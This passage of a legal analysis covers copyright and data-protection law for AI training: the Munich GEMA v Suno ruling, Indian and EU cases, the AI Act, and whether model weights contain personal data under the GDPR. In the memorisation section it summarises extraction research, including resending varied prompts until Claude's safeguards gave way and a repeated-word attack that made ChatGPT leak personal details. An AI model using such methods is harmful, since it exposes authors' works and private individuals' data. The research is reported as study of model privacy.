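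Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a service that generates songs from written requests. According to *Muscles from Munich* (2026), a commentary written after the hearing, GEMA's claim against Suno was its first to explicitly include training done only in the United States. Both sides agreed that Suno's training took place only there.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) sets out the facts and the ruling. GEMA sued in January 2025 over six works, including Boney M.'s "Rasputin" and Alphaville's "Forever Young", relying on the music, not the lyrics. Suno accepted that the works were in its training data and that it had obtained them by stream-ripping, which means saving a YouTube stream as a permanent file. This bypasses a technical measure that YouTube uses to prevent copying. GEMA also submitted songs that Suno's service had generated from prompts giving a title, some lyrics and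 a style.

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. Part of the decision followed the OpenAI ruling. The court found that two versions of Suno's model stored on German servers had memorised the works, since short, open-ended prompts were enough to reproduce substantial parts of them. Storing those versions infringed German copyright. The court also held Suno, not its users, responsible for the generated songs. Suno objected that GEMA had engineered the results, in places by repeating a prompt more than 100 times. The court answered that the prompts were simple and that the model and its training data had determined the output.

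Before it could rule on the training in the United States, the court needed jurisdiction over that claim. Germany has no code that sets out when its courts may hear cases against defendants from outside the EU, so judges extend the rules that determine which local court hears a domestic case. For collecting societies such as GEMA, one of these rules is section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act. Its first paragraph assigns a claim to the court for the place where the infringement happened or where the defendant is based. If different courts would be competent for a society's claims against the same infringer, the second paragraph lets the society bring them all before any one of those courts.

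According to *Muscles from Munich*, the second paragraph was traditionally aimed at travelling showmen, who might infringe the same rights in one town after another. Suno had infringed in Germany by storing the model and delivering its output there, and GEMA asked the court to apply the paragraph across borders so that the same lawsuit could cover the American training. According to the commentary, nothing in the wording prevents this, but the result would be exorbitant because it lets a German claimant bring a foreign defendant to a German court over conduct abroad. A possible justification is that German law regulates collecting societies heavily and obliges them to grant licences on appropriate terms.

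The court accepted GEMA's reading. Only collecting societies can use section 131, so a record label, publisher or photographer would need another basis for the court's jurisdiction over the American training. They can still sue in Germany over a model stored there or output delivered there.

Once the court accepted the claim, Article 8 required it to apply American copyright law. Before the judgment, *Muscles from Munich* suggested that the judges might first order expert evidence on American law, as German procedure allows, but the court analysed fair use itself.

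The American statute lists four factors of fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Suno could point to the two Californian rulings of 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which training had counted as fair use. The Munich judges distinguished them because nobody in those cases had shown that the models' output closely reproduced the books or harmed their market. Suno's output was substantially similar to the songs, even with unspecific prompts, and the court considered its service a competitor that listeners could use instead. It therefore found that the training was not fair use.

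The Munich court's reading of the American cases is plausible, because American judges also give weight to market harm. But the court was predicting unsettled foreign law without an American expert. Universal and Sony are suing Suno over its training in the United States, and Bristows expects those cases to test the fair use doctrine. If an American court finds for Suno, it and the Munich court will have reached opposite conclusions about the same training under the same American statute.

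The court barred Suno from using the works to train its models, storing them in its models, offering in Germany a model trained on them, or creating infringing adaptations through its output. The training order expressly covers copying "within the territory of the United States of America". GEMA also asked for information and damages, and the court has not yet set the amount of damages. The judgment is not final. Whether an American court would enforce an order about conduct in America is a separate question.

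Bristows calls this the first European ruling to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability, but the court applied German copyright law only to the storage and output in Germany. Its power to try the case and issue an order extended to the training in America, which it judged under American copyright law. If American law had clearly permitted the training, GEMA's claim over it would have failed, and the gap that Poesen describes would have remained open.

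### Indian law and content accessed from India

The Delhi High Court has instead applied Indian law. ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI there in November 2024 over the use of its reports to train ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that it had no servers in India and had trained its models elsewhere. It added that it could not delete the training data as ANI wanted, because US lawsuits required it to preserve the data.

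In July 2026 the court found that Indian law applied because the content had been accessed from India. India is not bound by Rome II, so its courts can use a connecting factor other than the place of copying. Like Peukert's proposal, the finding bases the link to a country on access to the work rather than the location of the processors, so a developer cannot avoid that link by renting servers abroad.

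The difficulty with such a rule is its reach, because developers collect text from websites all over the world. If access were enough for every country's copyright law to apply, a single training run would have to comply with the law of each country whose websites the developer had used, and the developer would have to follow the strictest to obey them all. OpenAI appealed, and the court listed the appeal for 5 December 2026.

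In December 2025 a committee under India's industry ministry proposed giving developers a compulsory licence to train on protected works and requiring them to pay royalties once they earned money from the model. Because the royalties would depend on revenue, nobody would have to establish where the copying had happened.

### The first case before the EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the court may not use it to settle the law on training done abroad. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites, including one about Lake Balaton. In 2023 that site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The summary included the dimensions of a special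 pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

Like Company sued Google in Hungary under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. It alleged that Google had used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

The question of where Google had done the training came up at the hearing in March 2026. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, asked about Rome II. Following the two steps of Article 8, Google answered that Hungarian law applied to the claim but could not apply to training done elsewhere.

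In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions on training, because they are hypothetical. Nothing suggested that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication. He still discusses training, including whether EU law can protect rights holders against training outside the Union, but cautions that his views on the hypothetical matters are sometimes only provisional. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises his general position that the text and data mining exception normally permits training.

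Szpunar is firmer about the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while answering a question, and he concludes that EU law may regulate this use consistently with territoriality. A publisher's right may be infringed, depending on whether the chatbot got past a paywall or similar barrier and on whether its answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone remains free to repeat the facts. On this approach, a European publisher can complain about answers without knowing where Google trained the model.

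The opinion does not bind the Court, but according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), the judges usually follow such opinions and should rule within about six months. If they follow this one, they will leave the questions on training unanswered, and national courts will keep deciding claims over foreign training without the Court's guidance.

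### Making copyright compliance a condition of sale

Under Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks, such as a large language model) on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider will identify and respect the opt-outs that copyright owners have declared. According to recital 106, in the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the copying for the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

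Scholars disagree about whether the Act extends EU copyright law to training done abroad. Poesen describes a group, including Peukert, who think it does whenever the provider sells the model in the EU. They argue that the copyright policy the Act requires would be meaningless if EU copyright law did not apply to the training. Poesen is not convinced, because an obligation to have a policy does not change the territorial scope of copyright.

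The text supports Poesen on this point. A recital cannot create a rule that the articles do not contain, and nothing in the articles gives the songwriter in Leipzig a claim for copying in Texas. The policy would still have a purpose without such a claim, because an American provider may still copy works in Europe when it collects data there, fine-tunes a model there or stores weights there that contain memorised works. But recital 106 makes it hard to limit the *regulatory* duty to copying within the EU. The provider can have a duty to the EU regulator to respect opt-outs in its American training without owing the songwriter damages for that training.

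*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the EU AI Act goes too far in regulating training done abroad. *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (Preiss, 2025) reports Quintais's objection that the Act tries to apply EU copyright rules to training outside the bloc, which conflicts with the territorial nature of copyright. An American developer that copied works lawfully under American law would have to follow European rules for copying that happened entirely in America. Because developers generally train one model for the whole world, the European opt-out would in practice also govern the training data behind the version sold to Americans.

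Defenders of the EU rule argue that it regulates the sale of a model, not the copying done abroad to train it. On this view, a developer that ignores European opt-outs when training abroad breaks no EU rule until it places the model on the EU market. The duty works like product safety law, which binds foreign manufacturers only if they sell in Europe. Developers can choose not to release a model in the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models.

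The comparison with product safety is imperfect because the EU objects to how the developer made the model. A car with weak brakes endangers its buyer, but a model trained on opted-out songs may work exactly like one trained without them. However, the EU already sets conditions on how some other goods and services are produced. It restricts the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, and in 2016 the Court of Justice held that this restriction can cover tests done outside the Union if the maker relies on the results to sell there. In 2011 the Court also upheld a law that charged airlines for the emissions of whole flights into EU airports, including the parts over the Atlantic.

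Given these precedents, the copyright duty would probably survive a legal challenge based on territoriality alone. It may be more vulnerable to political opposition. After the United States, China and India objected to the airline charges, the EU suspended them for flights to and from most countries outside Europe.

The duty is also weaker than its critics and supporters sometimes suggest. Under the Act's preamble, the regulator checks whether a provider has a policy but does not go through the training data work by work. If a developer ignores a songwriter's opt-out, she may complain to the regulator, but she gets no compensation that way. In the Suno case, however, the Munich court held that a provider that meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties can still be liable for infringement.

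In a 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI, the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and for non-compliant models to be kept off that market. The resolution has no legal force, and only the Commission can propose the legislation it would need. Before regulators could exclude a model under such a law, someone would have to establish which works the developer had copied abroad and whether EU law would have allowed the copying. The AI Act does not require regulators to do this.

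## Whether model weights contain personal data

The Munich judges found song lyrics in a model's weights, and weights can also contain sentences about people. If they do, the GDPR applies to the weights themselves, and a company subject to the GDPR needs a legal basis to store, copy or run them. Otherwise, the weights fall outside the GDPR, though it still covers the collection of personal data for training and any answer that describes a real person.

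### How researchers find training text in a model

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these predictions with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The adjustments from billions of passages usually blend into general patterns of language. But if the same passage appears often, they can add up until the model, given the opening, assigns nearly all the probability to the correct next token at each step. Anyone who types the opening can then get the rest, even though nobody chose to store the passage. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that language models are personal data, notes that this memorisation increases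 with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt.

To measure memorisation, a researcher splits a passage in two, gives the model the first part, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce the second part word for word.

This is a demanding test. For a model to produce a 50-token continuation half the time, the probabilities it gives the 50 tokens must average about 98.6% (the geometric mean, which is the fiftieth root of 0.5). At 90% per token, the chance of producing the whole continuation is about one in 200, and at 50% it is below one in a quadrillion. A model that passes has memorised the text, unless the text is predictable anyway, like a list of the months.

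In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They cut the books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and computed the probability that a model would produce the last 50 tokens given the first 50. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above 50% for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% in an earlier Llama model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised very little of most books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the figure was 0.13%.

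As with Stable Diffusion and its images, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B are too small to hold most of its training text. Its 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is more than 400 times as much. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models of this kind can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which would be about 32 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 70B. But a name, an address and a phone number need only about 100 bytes, so a thousandth of that capacity would hold about 300,000 such entries.

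Outsiders can only send prompts to a model offered by remote access. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used prompts to try to extract books from four models released in early 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, repeatedly asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without the researchers having to bypass their safeguards. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers had to resend the request with small random changes until a version got past its safeguards, and in one case they recovered 95.8% of a book. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and stopped after 4%. The companies have since released several newer generations, which may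 behave differently. But the study shows that a model's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that the text is absent from the weights.

Researchers have also extracted personal details, which are much rarer in training data than a bestseller. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside the news and 32 contained contact details. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began reproducing training data. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 memorised passages, and nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

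A model can also return a fact about someone without reproducing any sentence from its training data. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot who heads Switzerland's data protection authority. The chatbot answers with his name, which the question did not contain.

### What a developer must prove

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, and told national authorities to assess each model separately.

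Some models contain personal data by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. The EDPB considers any other model trained on personal data anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

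A model fails this test if even one person is identifiable. The developer has to consider people who were never meant to have the model file, such as a thief. A filter on a chatbot's answers protects only against people who try to extract data by querying it. The regulator can expect more testing of a model that anyone may download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to support the claim. The regulator may look at:

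- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it filtered out or masked personal data before training;
- the training method, especially differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model comes out almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included;
- audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned;
- tests against known attacks, such as attempts to make the model recite training data or to work out whether a given person's record was in it;
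- records of all this, including the ratio of training data to weights and the information passed to companies that use the model.

None of these items is decisive, and passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. If the regulator cannot confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the developer breached its duty to be able to show compliance.

The weights of a small model that forecasts electricity demand from thousands of household meters might contain no personal data. The weights of a large chatbot model probably do, since people can get correct information about many living politicians, athletes and officials in its training data by asking it ordinary questions.

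### Hamburg's case that the weights are only patterns

Five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached the opposite conclusion. The commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) holds that a language model stores no personal data, so storing one on a server is not processing under the GDPR. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

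The HmbBfDI's main argument starts from how a model splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is about anyone, and each also appears in unrelated words. The weights record only that "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts, which is a fact about German. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data, but those exist to point to a particular car or device, and through it to a person. In the HmbBfDI's view, the fragments in a model have no such function.

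This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A computer stores "Mia Müller has lied" as a row of numbers, and the number for "M" also appears in "Munich". The information is in the order of the pieces. If a model reliably puts the pieces in the right order when given the right opening, the weights must somehow determine that order. A compressed list of patients contains no readable sentence either, but it is clearly personal data.

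The commissioner anticipated part of this objection, arguing that someone with the key to an encrypted file can restore all of it, whereas no method restores all of a model's training data. But data can be personal under the GDPR even if the rest of the dataset cannot be recovered. A water-damaged address book, for example, still contains personal data about the people whose entries are legible.

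The comparison with a compressed file fails in one respect, because decompression returns the same text every time, while a model mixes memorised text with plausible inventions. Someone who asks about an obscure person may get a correct phone number, an invented one or a number belonging to someone else. In the commissioner's view, attackers can tell which kind of number they have only by checking the training data, which is rarely public. That is often true, but less so for someone who holds the weights, who can check whether the model assigns a very high probability to an otherwise unpredictable string of digits, a sign of memorisation.

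The commissioner also argued that an attack takes disproportionate effort and might be a crime under German law. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if such obstacles make its use unlikely in practice. When others cited the $200 attack on ChatGPT, the commissioner replied that the $200 did not cover the researchers' expertise and time, or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

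This argument is stronger for private individuals than for public figures. Anyone can learn about a head of government from a chatbot without an extraction attack. Most private people appear in the training data once or twice if at all, and probably nobody could recover anything about them from the weights. The extraction studies of 2025 and 2026 do not contradict that, because they measured famous books. But the Board's test covers anyone in the training data, so the developer still fails it if data about even a few people can be recovered.

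The commissioner's view has not prevailed among regulators. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by noting that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The Board's opinions do not bind companies, but if a national authority departs from one, the Board can settle the matter with a binding decision under the GDPR.

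### Personal data for one holder and not for another

In September 2025, the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about whether the same information can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The case did not involve AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over Spain's Banco Popular in 2017 and invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list linking the codes to the names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

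The Court held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for everyone who has them. If Deloitte had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people who wrote the comments, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the SRB. This did not excuse the SRB's failure to inform people when it collected their data, because it knew who they were at that time.

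The ruling seems to suit companies that run somebody else's model. A hospital that downloads the weights, for example, does not have the developer's training data, so it might argue that it is in Deloitte's position.

The comparison is weak for a large language model. Deloitte lacked the list of names it needed to identify people, but anyone who has the weights, including the hospital, can type a name and read the answer, or describe a person and get the name. The law firm VISCHER regards the prompt as the key to identification, so it would decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to write such a prompt. On that approach, the same weights could be anonymous in a tool that sorts invoices even though they would be personal data behind an open chatbot.

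Regulators are less receptive to this idea. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, caution against relying on a holder's lack of motive, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A legal ban on identifying people normally counts in the holder's favour, but a contractual ban does not count as a legal ban, so a licence that forbids users to extract personal data is not enough.

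The draft accepts the Court's relative approach. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) concludes that, in practice, anonymity therefore depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

Whether model weights count as personal data depends partly on how they are deployed. If they are personal data for the developer, they are also personal data for a data centre that stores them on the developer's instructions. A company that downloads open weights and decides for itself how to use them is assessed on its own means of identifying people. A developer that publishes weights has to consider whether anyone who might download them could identify people. If a holder is likely to pass data to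 someone who may well be able to identify people, the EDPB treats the data as personal in that transfer and, indirectly, for the holder as well. Sending weights abroad could therefore fall under Chapter V of the GDPR even if the sender could not identify anyone.

The draft also has a useful method for separating memorised facts from good guesses. It compares the results of processing two datasets in the same way, one that includes John Smith and a copy without any of his data. If both results allow the same conclusion about him, it comes from knowledge about people in general, but if only the first does, it comes from his data. For example, a model asked to guess Mia Müller's nationality would answer "German" even if it had never processed a word about her, but it could not name the Swiss commissioner without any text about him.

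Training a second large model to settle one person's complaint is impractical, so the EDPB also accepts tracing how a conclusion came about or showing that general knowledge would have led to it. Differential privacy comes closest to satisfying the test for everyone at once, because it limits how much any one person's data can change the model.

The draft also gives an example that helps developers. If a technique gets one employee's salary right but nobody can tell which one, it does not identify anyone. A developer could say the same of a model if nobody can tell its correct answers from its false ones. But the draft also treats a mixed dataset as personal data if the holder does not handle the personal and anonymous parts separately, which counts against developers. A company can split a spreadsheet into personal and anonymous columns, but it cannot separate the few weights that encode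 a person's address from the rest, because each weight contributes to many outputs. On this reasoning, a small amount of memorised personal data would bring the whole model file under the GDPR.

The assessment can also change even if the weights don't. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of identifying people, and anonymous data becomes personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. A developer can retest a model on its own servers every year, but it can do little about weights published in 2024 if they have become easier to search by 2026.

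### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to write a relative approach into the GDPR by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Millendorf, in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the proposal would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, and would not become so merely because a later recipient could. This last part departs from the Court's view of handing data to someone who can identify the person, so it would have helped anyone who passes on weights without being able to identify the people in them.

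The member states rejected the change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes a draft of 20 February 2026 that no longer contained the new definition. The EDPB and the EDPS had objected that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Tar (2026), *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that by September governments were considering a narrower rule. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the people concerned. The general definition would stay as it was.

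The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the two institutions must agree before anything changes.

Even if the amendment on pseudonymisation passes, it may make little difference to language models. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key separate. Training a model does not do this, and a user can get a name and a fact about that person in the same answer. Developers have more to gain from other parts of the Council's position, which clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data and allow some use of sensitive data for it. Those changes would make it easier to justify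 having personal data in a model, but would not settle whether a model contains any.

### When the training was unlawful

If the Austin company trained its medical model on patients' forum posts without a valid legal basis, later use of the model may also be unlawful, depending on who uses it and whether the weights contain personal data. The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios.

If the weights contain personal data and the Austin company runs the model itself, a regulator's order about the training can also affect the chatbot. For example, an order to delete the patients' data would stop the company from processing that data in the model. If the company relies on its legitimate interests as the legal ground for running the chatbot, those interests must be weighed against people's rights, and the unlawful training counts against the company.

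If the weights contain personal data and a clinic in Berlin runs the model, the clinic is responsible for its own processing. It should have checked, as thoroughly as the risk warrants, where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. It cannot claim it was unaware of a published decision against the developer. This partly answers the question Wang, Selbst and colleagues raised about people who adapt a model whose original training broke the GDPR. The Hamburg commissioner would not have required these checks, on the view that the developer alone is responsible for violations in training.

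If the company trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the weights, and the earlier breach should not affect their use. The GDPR still covers whatever patients later type into the chatbot. This gives developers some incentive to train a model unlawfully and anonymize it afterwards, although the regulator can still punish the training. For a large language model, proving anonymity may be harder than finding a legal ground for the training.

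### Access, correction and erasure

If weights are personal data, people have the right to ask what a company holds about them, to have errors corrected and, under certain conditions, to have their data deleted. These rights rest on the assumption that the company can find a person's data.

A face-recognition service can usually find and delete the data it holds about a particular person. In a typical service, a neural network turns a photograph of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A database stores one list for each picture, with a link to its source. Each entry is about one person and exists to recognise that person, so it would count as personal data even under Hamburg's test. The GDPR also gives special protection to biometric data used for identification. Someone who wants access can send a photograph, and the company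 can search for matching entries. It can also delete those entries without changing the network.

Developers often train a face-recognition network with a final layer that has one set of weights for each person in the training photographs, and those weights work much like a template of that person's face. Developers normally remove this layer before using the network on new faces. If they leave it in, the model file contains data about each of those people. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed that an attacker with only a person's name and access to a face classifier could reconstruct a recognisable image of that person's face.

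A language model doesn't store records that a company can search for a person's name. To answer a request for access, the company can enter the name in various prompts and report the results, but it can't promise that the list is complete, because a different prompt might produce other information. In 2024, the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave wrong answers about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block certain answers but could not correct the information. In a case like this, the model may have no stored date to correct and may simply be generating a plausible one.

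The Hamburg commissioner would limit these rights to the system's inputs and outputs, so the person could have a false answer corrected but could not demand a change to the weights. That may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood, but it gives no protection if someone else runs the weights without the company's filters.

The reliable way to remove personal data from a model's weights is to delete it from the training set and train again, which for a large model can cost many millions of dollars. Developers can instead try "unlearning", which means further training meant to suppress particular content, but the suppression can be shallow. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books produced memorised text from them again after it was fine-tuned on general encyclopaedia-style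 information about the series. A developer who hosts the model can control who fine-tunes it, but once people have downloaded the weights, neither unlearning nor retraining changes their copies.

### Orders to delete a whole model

Regulators can go further than individual requests. The EDPB lists fines, a temporary limit on processing, and deletion of the part of the dataset that was used unlawfully. If that is impossible, a regulator may order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself. It must consider proportionality, including the harm to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, and whether the company could retrain the model instead. Deletion would be easier to justify for a face-recognition system built on unlawfully collected photographs than for a general-purpose language model with millions of users that was trained on trillions of tokens, some of them used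 unlawfully.

An order to delete a model does not require the weights to be personal data, because it remedies the unlawful training. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but in 2021 its Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The Commission alleged that the company had deceived those users.

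The classification matters more for copies that others hold. An order against the Austin company does not bind a Berlin clinic that has already downloaded the weights. If the weights are personal data, the clinic has its own duties, patients can ask it directly to erase their data, and the Austin company may have to notify it of any erasure. If they are not, the regulator can act against the company that trained the model, but the GDPR gives the regulator no power over the clinic's copy.

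## Whether moving weights across a border is a data transfer

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A developer whose weights contain personal data may therefore need a legal mechanism before sending them out of the area. Chapter V binds a company only if the GDPR already covers what that company is doing, so a lawyer has to check this first.

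### Which companies the GDPR covers

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to all processing of personal data connected with the activities of a company's office or other establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. It also applies when a company with no EU establishment processes the data of people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. The test applies to each activity separately, so the GDPR can cover the Austin company's handling of German customers' chats without covering its payroll in Texas.

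Training is harder to classify. The company could argue that it trained one model for the whole world before it had any European customers, so the training was unrelated to offering a service in Germany. A regulator could answer that the service would not exist without the training. The regulator seems to have the better argument if the company planned a European launch from the start. Its argument is weaker if a research laboratory trained the model and someone else later sold access to it.

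### Conditions for sending data abroad

A company can send personal data to any country that the European Commission has found to protect such data adequately. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) gives the standard as protection "essentially equivalent" to that under EU law. The Commission has made this finding for Japan, South Korea, the UK and others, but not for India.

For other countries, the usual tool is standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafted and the sender and recipient sign. The recipient promises to use the data only for the agreed purposes, keep it secure, limit whom it passes the data to, and delete or return it at the end. It also promises to tell the sender if a government demands the data. The people whose data it is can enforce many of these promises, although they did not sign the contract.

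A contract between two companies does not bind the recipient's government. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice therefore required the sender to check whether the recipient country's law and practice would stop the recipient from keeping to the contract. This check is called a transfer impact assessment. If it reveals a problem, the sender must add protection, such as encryption with a key that stays in Europe, or stop the transfer.

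Article 49 allows exceptions in particular situations, such as when the person whose data is being transferred explicitly consents after being told of the risks. Developers can hardly rely on consent for a model, because they would need it from everyone whose data the model has memorised, and they usually do not know who those people are.

### The framework for the United States

The Commission's adequacy decision for the United States, adopted on 10 July 2023, covers only American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by publicly committing to its privacy principles. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Court of Justice struck down both earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian lawyer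 Max Schrems.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the American body that reviews Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, according to Wery's *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice. Microsoft has permission to support the Commission in the case, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). As of 19 November 2026, the Court of Justice had not yet ruled, so the framework remains in force.

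A newer problem concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the framework relies on to hold companies to their commitments. The European Commission's decision refers to the FTC's independence, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The Vienna group noyb, of which Schrems is honorary chair, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), and in July the EDPB asked the European Commission to review the framework. At a conference in November, officials from both governments maintained that the FTC can still enforce the companies' commitments. Schrems's lawyers were preparing a new challenge but had not filed it. Latombe's appeal may not resolve the FTC problem, because the General Court judged the decision on the facts of 2023, when the president could not remove a commissioner without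 cause.

For now, a German developer can send weights containing personal data to an American company on the list without signing clauses. If the Court of Justice annuls the decision, the developer can switch to clauses, but its transfer impact assessment would have to address whatever the Court found wrong with American law.

### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must be met:

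1. The GDPR covers the sender for the processing in question.
2. The sender discloses the data to a different organisation, or otherwise makes it available to that organisation.
3. The recipient is in a country outside the EEA.

For a transfer to occur under the GDPR, the sender and recipient must each be a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. Sending data to a recipient abroad can be a transfer even if the GDPR covers that recipient, because a foreign government may demand the data and European regulators may find it hard to enforce their decisions in that country. The Commission wrote its 2021 standard contractual clauses for recipients that the GDPR does not cover, and in 2023 it was preparing another set for recipients that it does cover.

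Making data available includes opening an account for someone, sharing a password or displaying the data on a screen abroad. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. But an employee who opens the company's database on a business trip abroad does not cause a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. The company still has to consider the risk, and the EDPB suggests it may have to forbid staff from taking laptops to certain countries.

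The five cases below assume that the weights contain personal data. If they do not, Chapter V does not apply to the weights, though it may still apply to prompts and training data.

### Sending and publishing weights from Europe

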